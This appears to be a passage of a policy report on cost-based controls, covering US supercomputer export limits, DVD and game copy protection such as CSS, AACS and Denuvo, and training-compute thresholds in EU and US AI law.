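The table gives the speed limit for civilian buyers in Tier 3. For the years before the tiers existed, it gives the speed at which the government classed a machine as a supercomputer. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report for Congress, traces the whole series. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000) set the 28,000 limit, and the bureau's *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001* (2001) made the next increase. A 2002 GAO report confirms the last two figures.

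| Date of decision | Limit (MTOPS) | Machines on the market around that time |
|---|---|---|
| June 1991 | 195 | Some Silicon Graphics workstations were over the limit by early 1993 |
| December 1993 | 1,500 | Servers sold through dealers reached 4,000 to 5,000 by mid-1995 |
| October 1995 | 7,000 | Machines above 2,000 were widely available by 1997 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | Apple's Power Mac G4 reached up to about 3,200 |
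| February 2000 | 20,000 | The fastest mass-market processor reached 3,000 to 4,000 by August |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | Makers expected eight-processor machines at 26,000 by early 2001 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | A new processor reached 6,100, and four of them about 24,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | A 32-processor Itanium server reached 190,000 |

From October 1995 to January 2002, the limit rose on average about 1.7-fold a year, slightly faster than the popular version of Moore's law. But the government left it unchanged for nearly four years, then raised it five times in thirty months. Each increase removed controls on more machines and, unlike a longer encryption key, did nothing to offset cheaper computing.

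### The test of a controllable gap

Goodman and colleagues asked when such a limit could work. They started from three premises: some important military tasks must require fast computers, unfriendly countries must be able to carry out those tasks, and governments must be able to control the machines. They used these premises to derive a lower and an upper bound for the limit.

The lower bound for an export limit is the most powerful computer that a target country can build itself or buy as a model that no one can track. The upper bound is the computing power needed for the least demanding important military task that such a computer can't perform. A limit between the two withholds computing power that the country needs and can't easily get elsewhere. If the lower bound rises past the requirements of every important military task, the controls no longer withhold anything useful.

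Whether a machine could be controlled depended partly on how companies sold it. A room-sized supercomputer came directly from its maker, whose engineers installed and serviced it. A server might pass through several dealers and end up on the second-hand market two years later. Manufacturers told researchers that tracking became difficult at between about 200 and several thousand units.

The study put the lower bound for mid-1995 at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS. To find the upper bound, the researchers asked people who ran military programs how small a computer could do the job. One group of tasks, including radar image processing and the development of acoustic sensors, started at about 7,000 MTOPS. Another, which included military weather forecasting, started at about 10,000. The gap between the bounds was narrow, and most military research tasks were already below it. McLoughlin and Fergusson give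 the example of the F-22 fighter, which engineers designed on a 958-MTOPS Cray. The study concluded that the computing power needed to design a working nuclear weapon was no longer controllable.

The gap could also close because better algorithms reduce the computing power a given task requires, as they do for training AI models. New tasks might need faster machines, but they would justify a limit only if unfriendly countries could carry them out.

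The study projected that the lower bound would reach about 7,500 MTOPS by late 1996 or 1997 and pass 16,000 before the end of the decade. It recommended a review at least once a year. The government set the civilian limit at 7,000 and kept it there until 1999, about two years after uncontrollable machines were projected to pass it.

GAO was less convinced that the machines could no longer be controlled. *Export Controls*, its 1998 review, found two significant limitations in the Stanford study, which had been a key element in the decision to relax the rules. The study's principal author also told GAO that nobody had assessed what military advantage particular countries would gain. In testimony that September, GAO reported that Tier 3 countries couldn't freely buy machines above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers, and that American manufacturers had reported no sales lost to foreign competitors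 in those countries.

The Bureau of Export Administration, however, said that the study had correctly predicted wide commercial availability of such machines by 1997. The two findings are compatible because GAO looked at foreign manufacturers, while the study also considered American machines that dealers and second-hand sellers could pass on. CISAC's 1998 follow-up study, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, judged the controls "still viable, although much weaker than in the past".

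### Mass-market machines reach the limit

The limits failed partly because ordinary computers became fast enough to exceed them. When President Bill Clinton visited Silicon Graphics in early 1993, an employee asked him to raise the limit because the company's workstations now exceeded it. The law classed them as supercomputers because its definition had not been updated.

Servers made the problem worse because buyers could upgrade them. In 1995 a small multiprocessor server cost at most a few hundred thousand dollars and was below the export limit. The owner could later add processor boards, without the maker's help or knowledge, until the machine was well above the limit. A full configuration might cost over a million dollars, and Goodman and colleagues note that money was the main remaining obstacle.

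In 1999 the limits reached a desktop computer, the entry-level Power Mac G4. Tom's Hardware's *Apple made marketing gold from the Power Mac G4 supercomputer export ban* gives its speed as 0.8 to 3.2 gigaflops, or billions of floating-point operations a second. Apple couldn't freely export it to about 50 countries. The company advertised it as a weapon that the Pentagon wanted to keep out of the wrong hands, and added, "As for Pentium PCs, well, they're harmless." Pessimists Archive's *This week the Macintosh turned 40* notes that Clinton had already announced a higher limit, effective January 2000.

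The restriction was probably milder than the advertisement suggested. The G4 was below the 7,000-MTOPS licence limit for civilian buyers, but it apparently exceeded the 2,000-MTOPS threshold above which military buyers needed a licence and exporters had to give notice of other Tier 3 sales. In early 2000 the government raised that threshold to 6,500 MTOPS. By then the G4, an office computer, had been subject to security checks for about four months, mainly because the rules were slow to change.

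By then officials were basing limits largely on what manufacturers were about to sell. They set the August 2000 limit at 28,000 MTOPS, just above the 26,000-MTOPS machines due early the next year. The 190,000-MTOPS limit matched a popular server design with 32 of Intel's Itanium processors. GAO objected that this approach did little to show which military tasks each increase made possible. An earlier Defense and Commerce study had listed 172 military applications that ran on machines up to 28,000 MTOPS, but the president's report to Congress covered only 22.

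### Linking permitted machines into a cluster

Buyers could also link several machines that were each below the limit. In such a cluster, software divides a problem among ordinary computers, which work on the parts at the same time and exchange results over a network. The licensing rules applied to individual machines, so a buyer could acquire the computers separately without applying for a licence.

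In 1995 Goodman and colleagues gave clusters little weight in setting their lower bound, because the networks linking the machines were ten to a hundred times worse, in either capacity or delay, than the connections inside an integrated supercomputer. Clusters worked well on problems that split into independent pieces, such as analysing many images, but poorly on weather prediction, where each part of the calculation repeatedly depends on results from neighbouring parts.

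Five years later, GAO called the whole control system "ineffective" because of clusters. Engineers had used readily available parts to build clusters that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the new Tier 3 limit. In theory, a dozen of the 6,100-MTOPS processors due that autumn would have been enough to reach that speed. India, a Tier 3 country, had a cluster at the Jawaharlal Nehru Centre for Advanced Scientific Research.

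The Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory estimated that clustering added only 10% to 30% to the price of the computers. By the earlier delay formula, a 30% surcharge delays a buyer by about seven months if computing costs halve every 18 months. Running a cluster also took a lot of manual work, but the laboratory thought this would be less of a problem in India and China, where skilled labour was plentiful and cheap.

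The 70,000 figure probably overstates what clusters could do, because adding up the ratings of separate machines ignores the time they spend exchanging data. Clusters were also too slow for some battlefield tasks. A limit could still make sense for specialised supercomputers, which a Defense Department official still wanted to control because they handled problems that couldn't be divided among machines. Industry experts estimated the market for them at around 300 a year.

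No limit on single machines would have stopped buyers from linking permitted machines together, and today's limits on AI chips share this weakness. Commerce's advisers considered replacing MTOPS with a processor count, a measure of power use or a standard speed test, but these would have had the same problem. Another proposal was to control networking equipment, but officials and manufacturers told GAO that it was already cheap and available around the world.

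### Time and information

The best argument for the limits is that they delayed other countries and helped the government see what those countries were buying. Goodman and colleagues write that effective controls make a country pay more, wait longer, go without the manufacturer's support, and risk being detected. On their forecast, a country that needed 7,000 MTOPS in mid-1995 could expect to wait one to two years for a machine that export controls could not effectively restrict. For a task needing 15,000 MTOPS, the wait might have been around four years.

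Export limits slowed India's access to fast computers but did not prevent it. In 1986 India's weather bureau received a Cray supercomputer under safeguards that barred other scientists from using it. Frustrated by these conditions and by the price of foreign machines, Indian institutes built their own from commercial chips. In 1992 they introduced the Param 8600, with a peak speed of 1.5 gigaflops. The United States and Japan raised their limit to about that level the following year. India had to spend years on engineering that it could have avoided by buying a machine, but it gained experienced engineers and a product it could export, including to Russia.

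Licensing also gave the government a reason to ask who was buying a computer and to object when one went somewhere it wasn't allowed. In 1997 a Hong Kong distributor allegedly sold a Sun computer without a licence to a Chinese military research institute. The computer was back in the United States by November. Russia reportedly evaded the rules to obtain 16 IBM computers for a nuclear weapons laboratory, and after two years of negotiation it agreed to move them to a civilian computing centre. The controls didn't stop either purchase, but they helped the government limit how long the buyer could use the machines.

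The government's information was patchy, though. GAO found in 1998 that exporters' reports on the buyers of fast computers were incomplete. By January 2002, inspectors had a backlog of about 700 visits, including some to computers that were no longer fast enough to fall under the controls.

### A new measure in 2006

In January 2001 Clinton said he supported ending the controls because no meaningful standard for them was left, but the 1998 law required him to keep them. The House voted 217 to 207 in 2003 against repealing that requirement. By 2004 new desktop computers reached 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, which would have put many of them over the 1996 limit for civilian buyers.

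The 190,000 limit lasted until the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) replaced MTOPS with adjusted peak performance that April. The new measure counts additions and multiplications on numbers at least 64 bits long, in trillions per second, and weights the result. According to GAO's *Export Controls and High Performance Computers*, the president told Congress that it better separated special-order supercomputers from readily available commercial systems. Critics cited by McLoughlin and Fergusson thought the new rule merely replaced one measure of speed with another while the technology kept changing and spreading.

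## Copy protection on DVDs, music and games

Film studios, record labels and game publishers also rely on cost to deter copying. Anyone can copy a digital file perfectly for almost nothing, so these companies add technology that makes copying harder, called digital rights management (DRM). Typically, the seller encrypts the work and attaches a licence, which might let the customer play it on three devices, for example. The customer's player then decrypts the work only as the licence allows.

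When two people encrypt their messages, an eavesdropper has the scrambled text but not the key. DRM has to work against the customer, who has both. A DVD player can't show a film without decrypting it, so the key must be somewhere inside the customer's player. Designers can make the key hard to find and extract, but they can't leave it out. DRM can therefore only increase the effort needed to get at the protected work, however long the key is.

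### CSS and the keys inside DVD players

Videotape had some natural protection against copying, because a copy of a copy looked worse than the original. Digital copies don't degrade, so the studios were reluctant to sell films on DVD until they had another form of protection. In 1996 they adopted the Content Scramble System (CSS), which the electronics companies Matsushita and Toshiba had proposed. CSS encrypted the film on the disc, and only players with the right keys could decrypt it. Manufacturers could license the keys for a modest fee, but had to keep them secret and build players that could play films but not copy them. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York described this history in its opinion in *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Reimerdes* (2000).

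CSS used 40-bit keys, which were short enough to find by brute force. In September 1999 Jon Johansen, a 15-year-old Norwegian, and two people he knew only by their online pseudonyms instead found the keys and the algorithm by analysing a licensed player. They wrote a program called DeCSS that decrypted DVDs, and Johansen posted it on his website. A 128-bit key would also have been in the player, so they could have found it the same way.

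After that, nobody else needed Johansen's skill. The studios' own expert downloaded DeCSS in seconds and used it to decrypt a shop-bought copy of *Sleepless in Seattle* in 20 to 45 minutes. The very large files were still slow to handle. The expert took 10 to 20 hours to shrink the film to fit on a one-dollar blank CD and match the sound to the picture again, though only one person had to do that for each film. The expert then swapped the film for a copy of *The Matrix* with a stranger from a chat room, which took about six hours.

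This second kind of friction did decrease as technology got cheaper. A compressed film was about 650 megabytes. Downloading it took 26 hours at the full rated speed of the 56-kilobit modems most people had, and about nine minutes on the 10-megabit connections that many university rooms already had.

### The 1998 ban on circumvention

The studios' copy protection also had legal backing. In October 1998, a year before DeCSS appeared, Congress passed the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA). *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Corley* (2001), a decision of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, explains that Congress feared digital copying was overwhelming ordinary copyright enforcement. Congress therefore chose to act before anyone had copied the work.

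Section 1201 of the copyright code, which the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Protection and Management Systems* sets out in full, contains two main bans. The first is on circumventing a technical measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work, and the second is on making, offering or supplying tools whose main purpose is circumvention. The first ban did not take effect until two years after the law passed, so when DeCSS came out, American law prohibited distributing the program but not yet using it to get past a DVD's access controls.

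The law has exceptions for encryption research, security testing and making programs work together. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can also exempt users of certain kinds of works if the ban keeps them from using those works lawfully. But those exemptions cover only the act of circumvention and don't allow anyone to supply the tools for it. Lawful users who aren't programmers, such as a film teacher with permission to decrypt a clip, may still have to work out how to do it without help.

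Copyright law already prohibited pirating the films. The DMCA made it possible to sue the few people who distribute tools for breaking copy protection, as well as the many who use them, even if the lock was weak. The defendants in the DeCSS case argued that a 40-bit cipher was too weak to "effectively control" anything. The district court rejected this because, under the statute, a measure only has to normally require a key or process that the copyright owner has authorised. The judge pointed out that, on the defendants' reading, a lock would lose its legal protection as soon as someone broke it, which is when the owner needs it most.

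### What the DeCSS lawsuit achieved

The studios first responded to DeCSS by sending letters demanding that websites remove it. Some sites complied and others refused. In January 2000 eight studios sued Eric Corley, publisher of the hacker magazine *2600*, who had posted the program with an article about it. Two other defendants settled. The judge, Lewis Kaplan, ordered Corley to take the program down while the case continued. Corley did so but kept a list of links to other sites that offered it, and by July the list had nearly 500 entries.

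Kaplan ruled for the studios in August and banned Corley from posting the program or knowingly linking to it. The appeals court upheld the order in November 2001. Like the appeals panel in the Bernstein case on encryption exports, Kaplan accepted that code is expressive. But he held that the government could still regulate what a program does, much as it can ban burglars' tools.

Kaplan's reasoning depended on how easily the program spread. A book pirate once needed a printing press, which the publisher could find and shut down. Kaplan compared this to a poisoned well, which stops making people ill once someone closes it. DeCSS was more like a contagious disease, since everyone who received it could pass on perfect copies of both the program and the films. Kaplan used the comparison to justify banning the tool, because it would be too late to act once people had it. But the comparison also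 supported Corley's objection that a ban was pointless when hundreds of sites already had copies. Kaplan admitted being troubled by this, but answered that if wide distribution prevented a ban, defendants would have every reason to spread a program widely before trial. Kaplan added that a court can forbid someone to burn a pasture even if another fire is already heading towards it.

The studios won a precedent that the law covers weak copy protection as well as strong, and they could threaten anyone in the United States who openly offered a decryption tool. But the ruling couldn't make CSS secure again. Kaplan compared the release of DeCSS to printing a bank vault's combination in a national newspaper, except that a bank can change its combination. Replacing CSS might have made the DVD players in more than five million American homes obsolete. Courts elsewhere also took a different view,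 and Johansen was acquitted in Norway. Volunteers still maintain a free library that lets media players open CSS discs, and they released a new version in July 2026.

The law also made some legitimate work riskier. The Congressional Research Service's *Anticircumvention under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act* mentions Edward Felten, a professor who had decrypted software protecting digital music and was threatened with liability for presenting his findings. Such research shows whether a lock works, so discouraging it can leave a weak lock in use longer.

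### Why one break is enough

In 2002 four Microsoft employees gave the general argument for why copy protection fails. Biddle, England and colleagues, in *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, use "darknet" to mean all the ways in which people share copied works, from swapping discs to file-sharing networks. They make three assumptions:

- Some fraction of users will be able to get any widely distributed work in a form they can copy.
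- People will copy a work if they can and if it interests them.
- Fast connections link the users.

The first assumption covers experts who break the copy protection and copies that leak before anyone applies it. Together, the three assumptions imply that once an unprotected copy of a work gets out, the work will reach everyone who wants it. This is a one-time break, like the release of PGP outside the United States.

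The average difficulty of breaking copy protection matters little when one person can share the result. Suppose breaking a film's protection takes 500 hours of skilled work, finding and downloading the unprotected copy takes an hour, and 100,000 people want the film. If they all had to break the protection themselves, hardly any would bother. If one person breaks it and shares the result, the break adds only 18 seconds of work per copy, and doubling its difficulty would add another 18 seconds.

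The lock has to hold against the most capable person who wants to open it. If one customer in a million can open it, and five million households own a player, then on average five households can. The chance that none can is e⁻⁵, or 0.7%. A lock that only one customer in ten million could open would raise that chance to 61%, but a market ten times as large would bring it back to 0.7%. The same reasoning applies to anything people can pass on as a file, including altered AI models.

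Biddle and colleagues distinguish weak systems such as CSS, in which breaking one player breaks them all, from systems in which the knowledge gained from one player doesn't help with the next. They also think that the sharing network matters more than the lock's design. Even a sophisticated lock would fail if copies reached everyone at once, but a weak one would work well if people could share only within small, isolated groups, because each group would need its own expert to break it.

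Copyright owners could also add friction to the sharing networks themselves. Lawsuits had already closed the central music sites and crippled Napster, which let users swap files directly but relied on a central index to find them. As the courts made Napster remove works from the index, its users left. Later networks had no central index, but a small fraction of their users supplied most of the files, and copyright owners could identify and sue them. Biddle and colleagues expected such lawsuits to keep hurting the large public networks. They also expected people to keep sharing among friends, where nobody could easily watch. They expected cheap storage and faster connections to make these small networks nearly as useful as the large ones.

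Even after DeCSS, DVDs sold far better than the industry had expected, probably partly because copying them was still inconvenient. Biddle and colleagues note that in 2002 only a very determined or price-sensitive person would download a film when renting it cost a few dollars. They advised sellers to compete with piracy on convenience and price.

### Replaceable keys and streaming

The Advanced Access Content System (AACS), which its designers published in 2005 for Blu-ray and the rival HD DVD format, limits the damage from a leaked key by making keys replaceable. It uses a standard cipher with 128-bit keys, so a brute-force search is infeasible. If someone extracts the keys from a player, the licensing body can revoke them, and discs made afterwards won't play with the old keys. Owners of that player need an update to play the new discs, but other players keep working.

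AACS fixed the two most obvious faults of CSS, its short keys and its inability to recover from a leak. But the player still had to contain the keys. In December 2006 an anonymous programmer released a tool that could decrypt HD DVDs if given the keys, and other people soon found and published some. The licensing body revoked keys in the spring of 2007, but a replacement key was circulating about a week before the first discs that used it went on sale.

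Revocation forces attackers to repeat their work after each change of keys, which gives new discs some time without a working break. It can't protect discs already on sale, since they have to keep working in the players people own, or films that someone has already decrypted. It helps most when a new release earns a lot before the next key leaks. In the spring of 2007, the next key leaked before the new discs were released.

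A streaming service has more control, because the customer's device must request each film from the provider's servers. The provider can refuse the request, close an account that several households appear to share, or quickly change the protection without issuing new discs. Biddle and colleagues wrote before streaming became common, but they analysed subscription television, which is structured similarly. Satellite and cable companies changed the keys to their broadcasts every few seconds, so a stolen key soon became useless unless someone could pass on each new one just as quickly. The more customers shared a key, the more damage a leak could do. Cable companies were therefore safer than satellite companies, because they could more cheaply send different signals to small groups of customers.

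None of this stopped a paying subscriber from recording a programme. In 2002 a video-capture card that cost about $100 was enough, and the recording could then spread like any other file. Control over access protects a streaming service better than any one film in its catalogue, because a pirate can copy the film but can't easily offer a large library that works on every television. Live sport benefits more from access control, because a match loses most of its value when it ends. Online games have the strongest protection, because part of the program runs only on the publisher's servers and the customer never receives a copy of that part.

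### Music sales after the labels dropped DRM

Biddle and colleagues predicted that a seller would probably earn more by leaving DRM off songs. A song with DRM costs money and is less useful than a pirated copy, while a song without DRM is just as useful as the pirated one. Researchers could later test this prediction.

The four major record labels removed DRM from their catalogues at different times. Laurina Zhang's *Intellectual Property Strategy and the Long Tail* (2014) used this as a natural experiment, comparing albums whose labels had removed DRM with albums whose labels had not. The sample contained 5,864 albums by 634 artists, according to Boing Boing's *Study shows removing DRM increased music sales*. The labels changed their policies for whole catalogues, so the comparison avoided the problem of labels choosing albums whose sales were already rising. The analysis also accounted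 for release date, genre and seasonal changes in sales.

Removing DRM increased digital music sales by 10% on average. Sales of less popular albums rose by 30%, while best-sellers gained nothing. TorrentFreak's *What Piracy?* reports a 41% increase for older albums that had sold fewer than 25,000 copies. A plausible explanation is that sharing helped people discover lesser-known music, while they already knew the hits.

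The labels had sold the same music for years on CDs, which mostly had no copy protection, so pirates didn't need to break the DRM on downloads. The DRM mainly inconvenienced paying customers, and the labels lost little protection by removing it. The study therefore doesn't show that piracy is good for sales in general, or what would happen to a product with no unprotected version in circulation.

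### What a few weeks are worth to a game

New computer games often have no unprotected version. Many publishers use Denuvo, a commercial system that makes a game's code hard to alter, so that pirates can't easily remove the part that checks for a valid purchase. A game with Denuvo may still reach piracy sites, but this can take weeks or months. The darknet argument implies that someone will eventually break the protection, but not how soon.

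William Volckmann of the University of North Carolina estimated what the delay is worth in a 2024 study of 86 Denuvo games released on the online shop Steam between September 2014 and December 2022. Some were cracked early, others late or never, so Volckmann could compare the revenue of cracked games with that of similar uncracked ones at the same age. According to WN Hub's *Cracking Denuvo protection in the release week results in a 20% drop* (2024), a game cracked in its first week earns about 20% less in total than it would have with Denuvo intact. The loss is about 5% if the crack comes after six weeks and close to zero after twelve.

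Suppose a game would earn $50 million if its protection were never cracked. A crack in the first week costs the publisher $10 million, and a crack after six weeks costs $2.5 million, so the delay is worth $7.5 million. The loss from a crack falls by roughly half every three weeks, so twelve weeks of protection are worth nearly as much to the publisher as permanent protection.

The estimates have some weaknesses. Publishers don't release weekly sales figures, so Volckmann estimated them from user reviews and player counts, as Slashdot's *The True Cost of Game Piracy* notes. Pirates also choose which games to crack, and if they first cracked games whose sales were about to fall anyway, the estimates would wrongly attribute the fall to the crack. heise's *Copy protection for games does not have to last long* reports that neither price nor user ratings predicted how quickly a game was cracked,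 which makes this bias less likely but doesn't rule it out. Press accounts of the average loss range from 15% to 20%, apparently because they summarise different figures, but they agree that the loss shrinks quickly with time.

Publishers must also weigh the revenue Denuvo saves against its fee and the sales they lose to people who dislike it. The fee and the lost sales continue after the benefit ends, so Volckmann suggests removing the protection after about three months. Square Enix often removes Denuvo from its games about half a year after release to avoid paying for the licence, according to InternetUA's *Denuvo тріщить по швах* (2026).

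The comparison with music suggests that a short-lived lock is worthwhile only if people have no other practical source of copies and most of the value being protected comes early. New games usually meet both conditions, while back-catalogue albums met neither. Medical records fail the second, because a lock that lasts twelve weeks only postpones the harm.

### Game protection in 2026

By September 2026 pirates were breaking Denuvo much faster. InternetUA reports that they cracked six well-known games in one day early that month, including *Mortal Kombat 1* and *Persona 3 Reload*. Most of the cracks came from voices38, an anonymous cracker on whom the piracy community had depended almost entirely. Someone else, known as 0xZeOn, cracked *Far Cry 5*.

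Most of these games were years old, so on Volckmann's figures the publishers lost very little. The losses could be larger for two newer releases. voices38 cracked Capcom's *Pragmata* about a month after release, when a crack would cost perhaps 8% to 10% of revenue if the loss declines smoothly between the study's estimates. Someone got past the protection on *LEGO Batman: Legacy of the Dark Knight* almost as soon as it appeared on Steam, so the loss could be close to the full 20%.

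Pirates had also begun to use hypervisors, programs that run underneath the operating system, to get past Denuvo without removing it. This method is less work for the cracker, but every player has to switch off some of Windows' security features to use it. Each user therefore again bears some of the burden of breaking the protection, and cautious people may decide the game isn't worth the risk to their computer.

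Denuvo responded by suing voices38 in mid-September over cracks for 26 games, though it first had to find out who voices38 was (McNally, 2026, *Denuvo sues voices38 over 26 alleged game cracks*). Less than two weeks later, the group behind the hypervisor method reportedly disbanded, and a member cited legal action as a concern (TweakTown, 2026, *Piracy group behind hypervisor-based Denuvo bypasses disbands following Denuvo's lawsuit against voices38*).

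Legal action is more likely to work here than it was against DeCSS. DeCSS opened practically every DVD, so nobody needed its authors once it was out. A Denuvo crack normally opens only one game, and the next game needs more skilled work from one of a handful of people. Deterring even a few of them won't remove existing cracks, but it can delay cracks of future games. This advantage would disappear if someone automated the work. InternetUA reports that voices38 seems to have improved the tools enough to work on almost any new release. If those tools became public, Denuvo would be in much the same position as CSS in 1999, except that Denuvo can still change its protection in the next version.

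## Training compute thresholds in European and American law

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty or limit applies. Since 2023, the US federal government, the European Union, and states including California and New York have used these thresholds to decide which AI developers must test their models, publish safety plans or report accidents.

A developer may cross a compute threshold freely if it accepts the duties that follow, whereas export limits and copy protection make an act harder. The threshold still depends on cost, because very large training runs are so expensive that a simple count of operations singles out a few rich companies. Lawmakers also assume that a model trained with too little compute to reach the threshold is probably too weak to need watching. Cheaper chips bring smaller developers over the threshold, and better algorithms let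 more capable models stay below it.

### The rules and their status

The table shows where the main rules stood in December 2026.

| Rule | Threshold | Status | Who can change the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ operations | Revoked | Secretary of Commerce, while it was in force |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 | European Commission |
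| California SB 1047 | 10²⁶ operations and a $100 million training cost | Vetoed in 2024 | A state agency, from 2027 |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | In force since January 2026 | Legislature, with yearly advice from a state department |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | Developers must register by January 1, 2027 | Legislature |
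| Illinois SB 315 | Modelled on the California and New York laws | Signed, starts in 2027 | Legislature |

President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 set the first of these thresholds in October 2023. Developers had to tell the government about any model they were training, or planned to train, with more than 10²⁶ operations. They also had to report how they protected the model's weights and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour, according to Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). The figure was a default that the Secretary of Commerce could replace. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) note in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* that no known model had crossed the threshold by the end of 2024, so the order could have applied only to training runs that were planned, under way or undisclosed. President Donald Trump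 revoked the order in January 2025.

The EU's AI Act sets a threshold ten times lower, presuming that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) gives the notification deadline as two weeks. Since August 2, 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

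The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, which adjusts part of a law without reopening the whole law. It can also designate a model trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP as having systemic risk if its abilities or impact match those of models above the threshold. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that ESM3, a protein model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, qualifies for this designation.

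California's first attempt, SB 1047, would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train, with a separate test for heavily fine-tuned versions. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. In his veto message, he questioned whether the state should regulate by cost and number of computations rather than by a system's actual risks.

SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, keeps the figure of 10²⁶ and counts any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) towards it. It replaces the test of training cost with a test of company size. A "large frontier developer" is one whose revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework. All developers above the compute threshold must report critical safety incidents within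 15 days, or within 24 hours if the danger is imminent.

New York amended its RAISE Act in March 2026 to adopt the same two figures. The state opened a registration portal in November, and companies will have to report safety incidents within 72 hours. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026). Illinois followed in July with a law modelled on the other two, according to Dougherty's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). It adds a yearly independent audit of developers' safety practices (Edinger, *Illinois' Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*, 2026). Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) notes that all three states let developers meet some duties by following equivalent federal standards,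 although Congress has not yet passed a comprehensive AI law.

### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler make the fullest case for counting operations. More training compute tends to lower a model's error on its training task, a model with lower error tends to be more capable, and a more capable model can do more harm. Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy for risk" because none of these correlations is tight. They would use it only to choose which models to examine further, and would base the precautions a developer must take on tests of what its model can do.

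Regulators in other fields also use thresholds. American environmental officials start a full risk assessment only if a contaminant exceeds a set concentration, and EU law places extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users.

A test of a model's abilities would be a better guide to risk than training compute, but nobody can run it before the model exists. Developers plan large training runs and can estimate the compute in advance, so a law can require good security from the first day of training, when a thief might already copy the weights. Compute is also harder to manipulate than a test score. A developer can make a model do badly on one test without making it much less useful, but training it with less compute and the same methods makes the whole model worse.

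Outsiders can also check the total computing used in training. One Nvidia A100, an AI chip from 2020, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at full speed, so reaching 10²⁶ operations would take about 10,000 of them running for a year. A cloud company can hardly overlook a customer of that size, and it can confirm how much computing the customer used without seeing the model's design or data.

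Finally, a compute threshold spares small developers, because training runs with more operations cost more. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that a run of 10²⁵ operations cost about $7 million and one of 10²⁶ about $70 million. They assumed a rather low rent of $1.80 an hour for an H100 and left out the cost of staff and preliminary experiments. A developer with a fixed $7 million could afford a tenth of the American threshold of 10²⁶. If chips improve 1.49-fold a year, as Epoch AI measured, the same budget would reach that threshold after 5.8 years. This protection for small developers erodes fairly slowly, although a company whose budget grows will reach the threshold sooner.

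Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training compute. Fine-tuning typically added about 1% to the total at the time, and the most they knew of was about 14%, excluding a small robotics model. Developers also fine-tune the same model many times, so measuring every version would be a burden. But they report that improvements after pre-training can add as much ability as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. Much of the recent progress has come from this later stage, so the European and Californian choice to count it now looks better.

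### Hooker's objections

The computer scientist Sara Hooker thinks lawmakers chose the wrong measure. Her paper *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) calls the existing thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She points in part to a public ranking of language models, on which small models increasingly beat much larger ones. For example, the 8-billion-parameter Aya 23 easily outperformed the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM. Better data, better training methods and more computation when the model is in use can make up for smaller size.

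These examples somewhat overstate the point because they compare parameter counts, and a small model trained on a lot of text can use more compute than its size suggests. The underlying claim still holds, and the estimates of algorithmic efficiency earlier in this report support it.

Hooker's other objections apply at any pace of progress. No government explained why it picked 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ rather than some other number, and researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities will appear at a given scale. Some known harms, such as toxic text and the leaking of private training data, occur in models far below either threshold. The rules of 2024 also left developers room to decide what counted as training, so a company could have kept its official compute total low without making its model safer.

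Hooker proposes replacing the fixed threshold with one that adjusts automatically each year to a percentile of the models released, and combining compute with other measures in a risk index. Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker misjudges the thresholds' purpose. They argue that the American order and the AI Act mostly use compute to trigger reporting and testing, and leave the final judgement to later evaluation.

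That reply works better when a harmless model crosses the threshold, because evaluation can show that it is harmless and the regulator can then relax the duties. A dangerous model below the threshold is never evaluated. In Europe, the Commission can partly remedy this by designating smaller models, provided that somebody notices them. SB 53 has no such exception because it defines a frontier model by compute alone. The missed information matters more because, as Ziosi, Singer and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify*, a main purpose of SB 53 is to produce evidence for later policy.

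### A FLOP line and a dollar line over three years

Lawmakers can draw the line in operations, as the AI Act does, or in money, as SB 1047 partly did. Suppose that hardware price-performance improves by a factor h every year and algorithmic efficiency by a factor a. Suppose also that a run of F operations costs P dollars today. After t years:

price of crossing a FLOP line = P / hᵗ

effective compute available below a FLOP line = F × aᵗ

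effective compute available below a dollar line = F × (a × h)ᵗ

A threshold set in dollars lets the abilities of models below it grow faster than a compute threshold does, by the extra factor h, because the same sum buys more operations each year. But the price of crossing it stays the same, so it doesn't gradually come to cover developers with small budgets.

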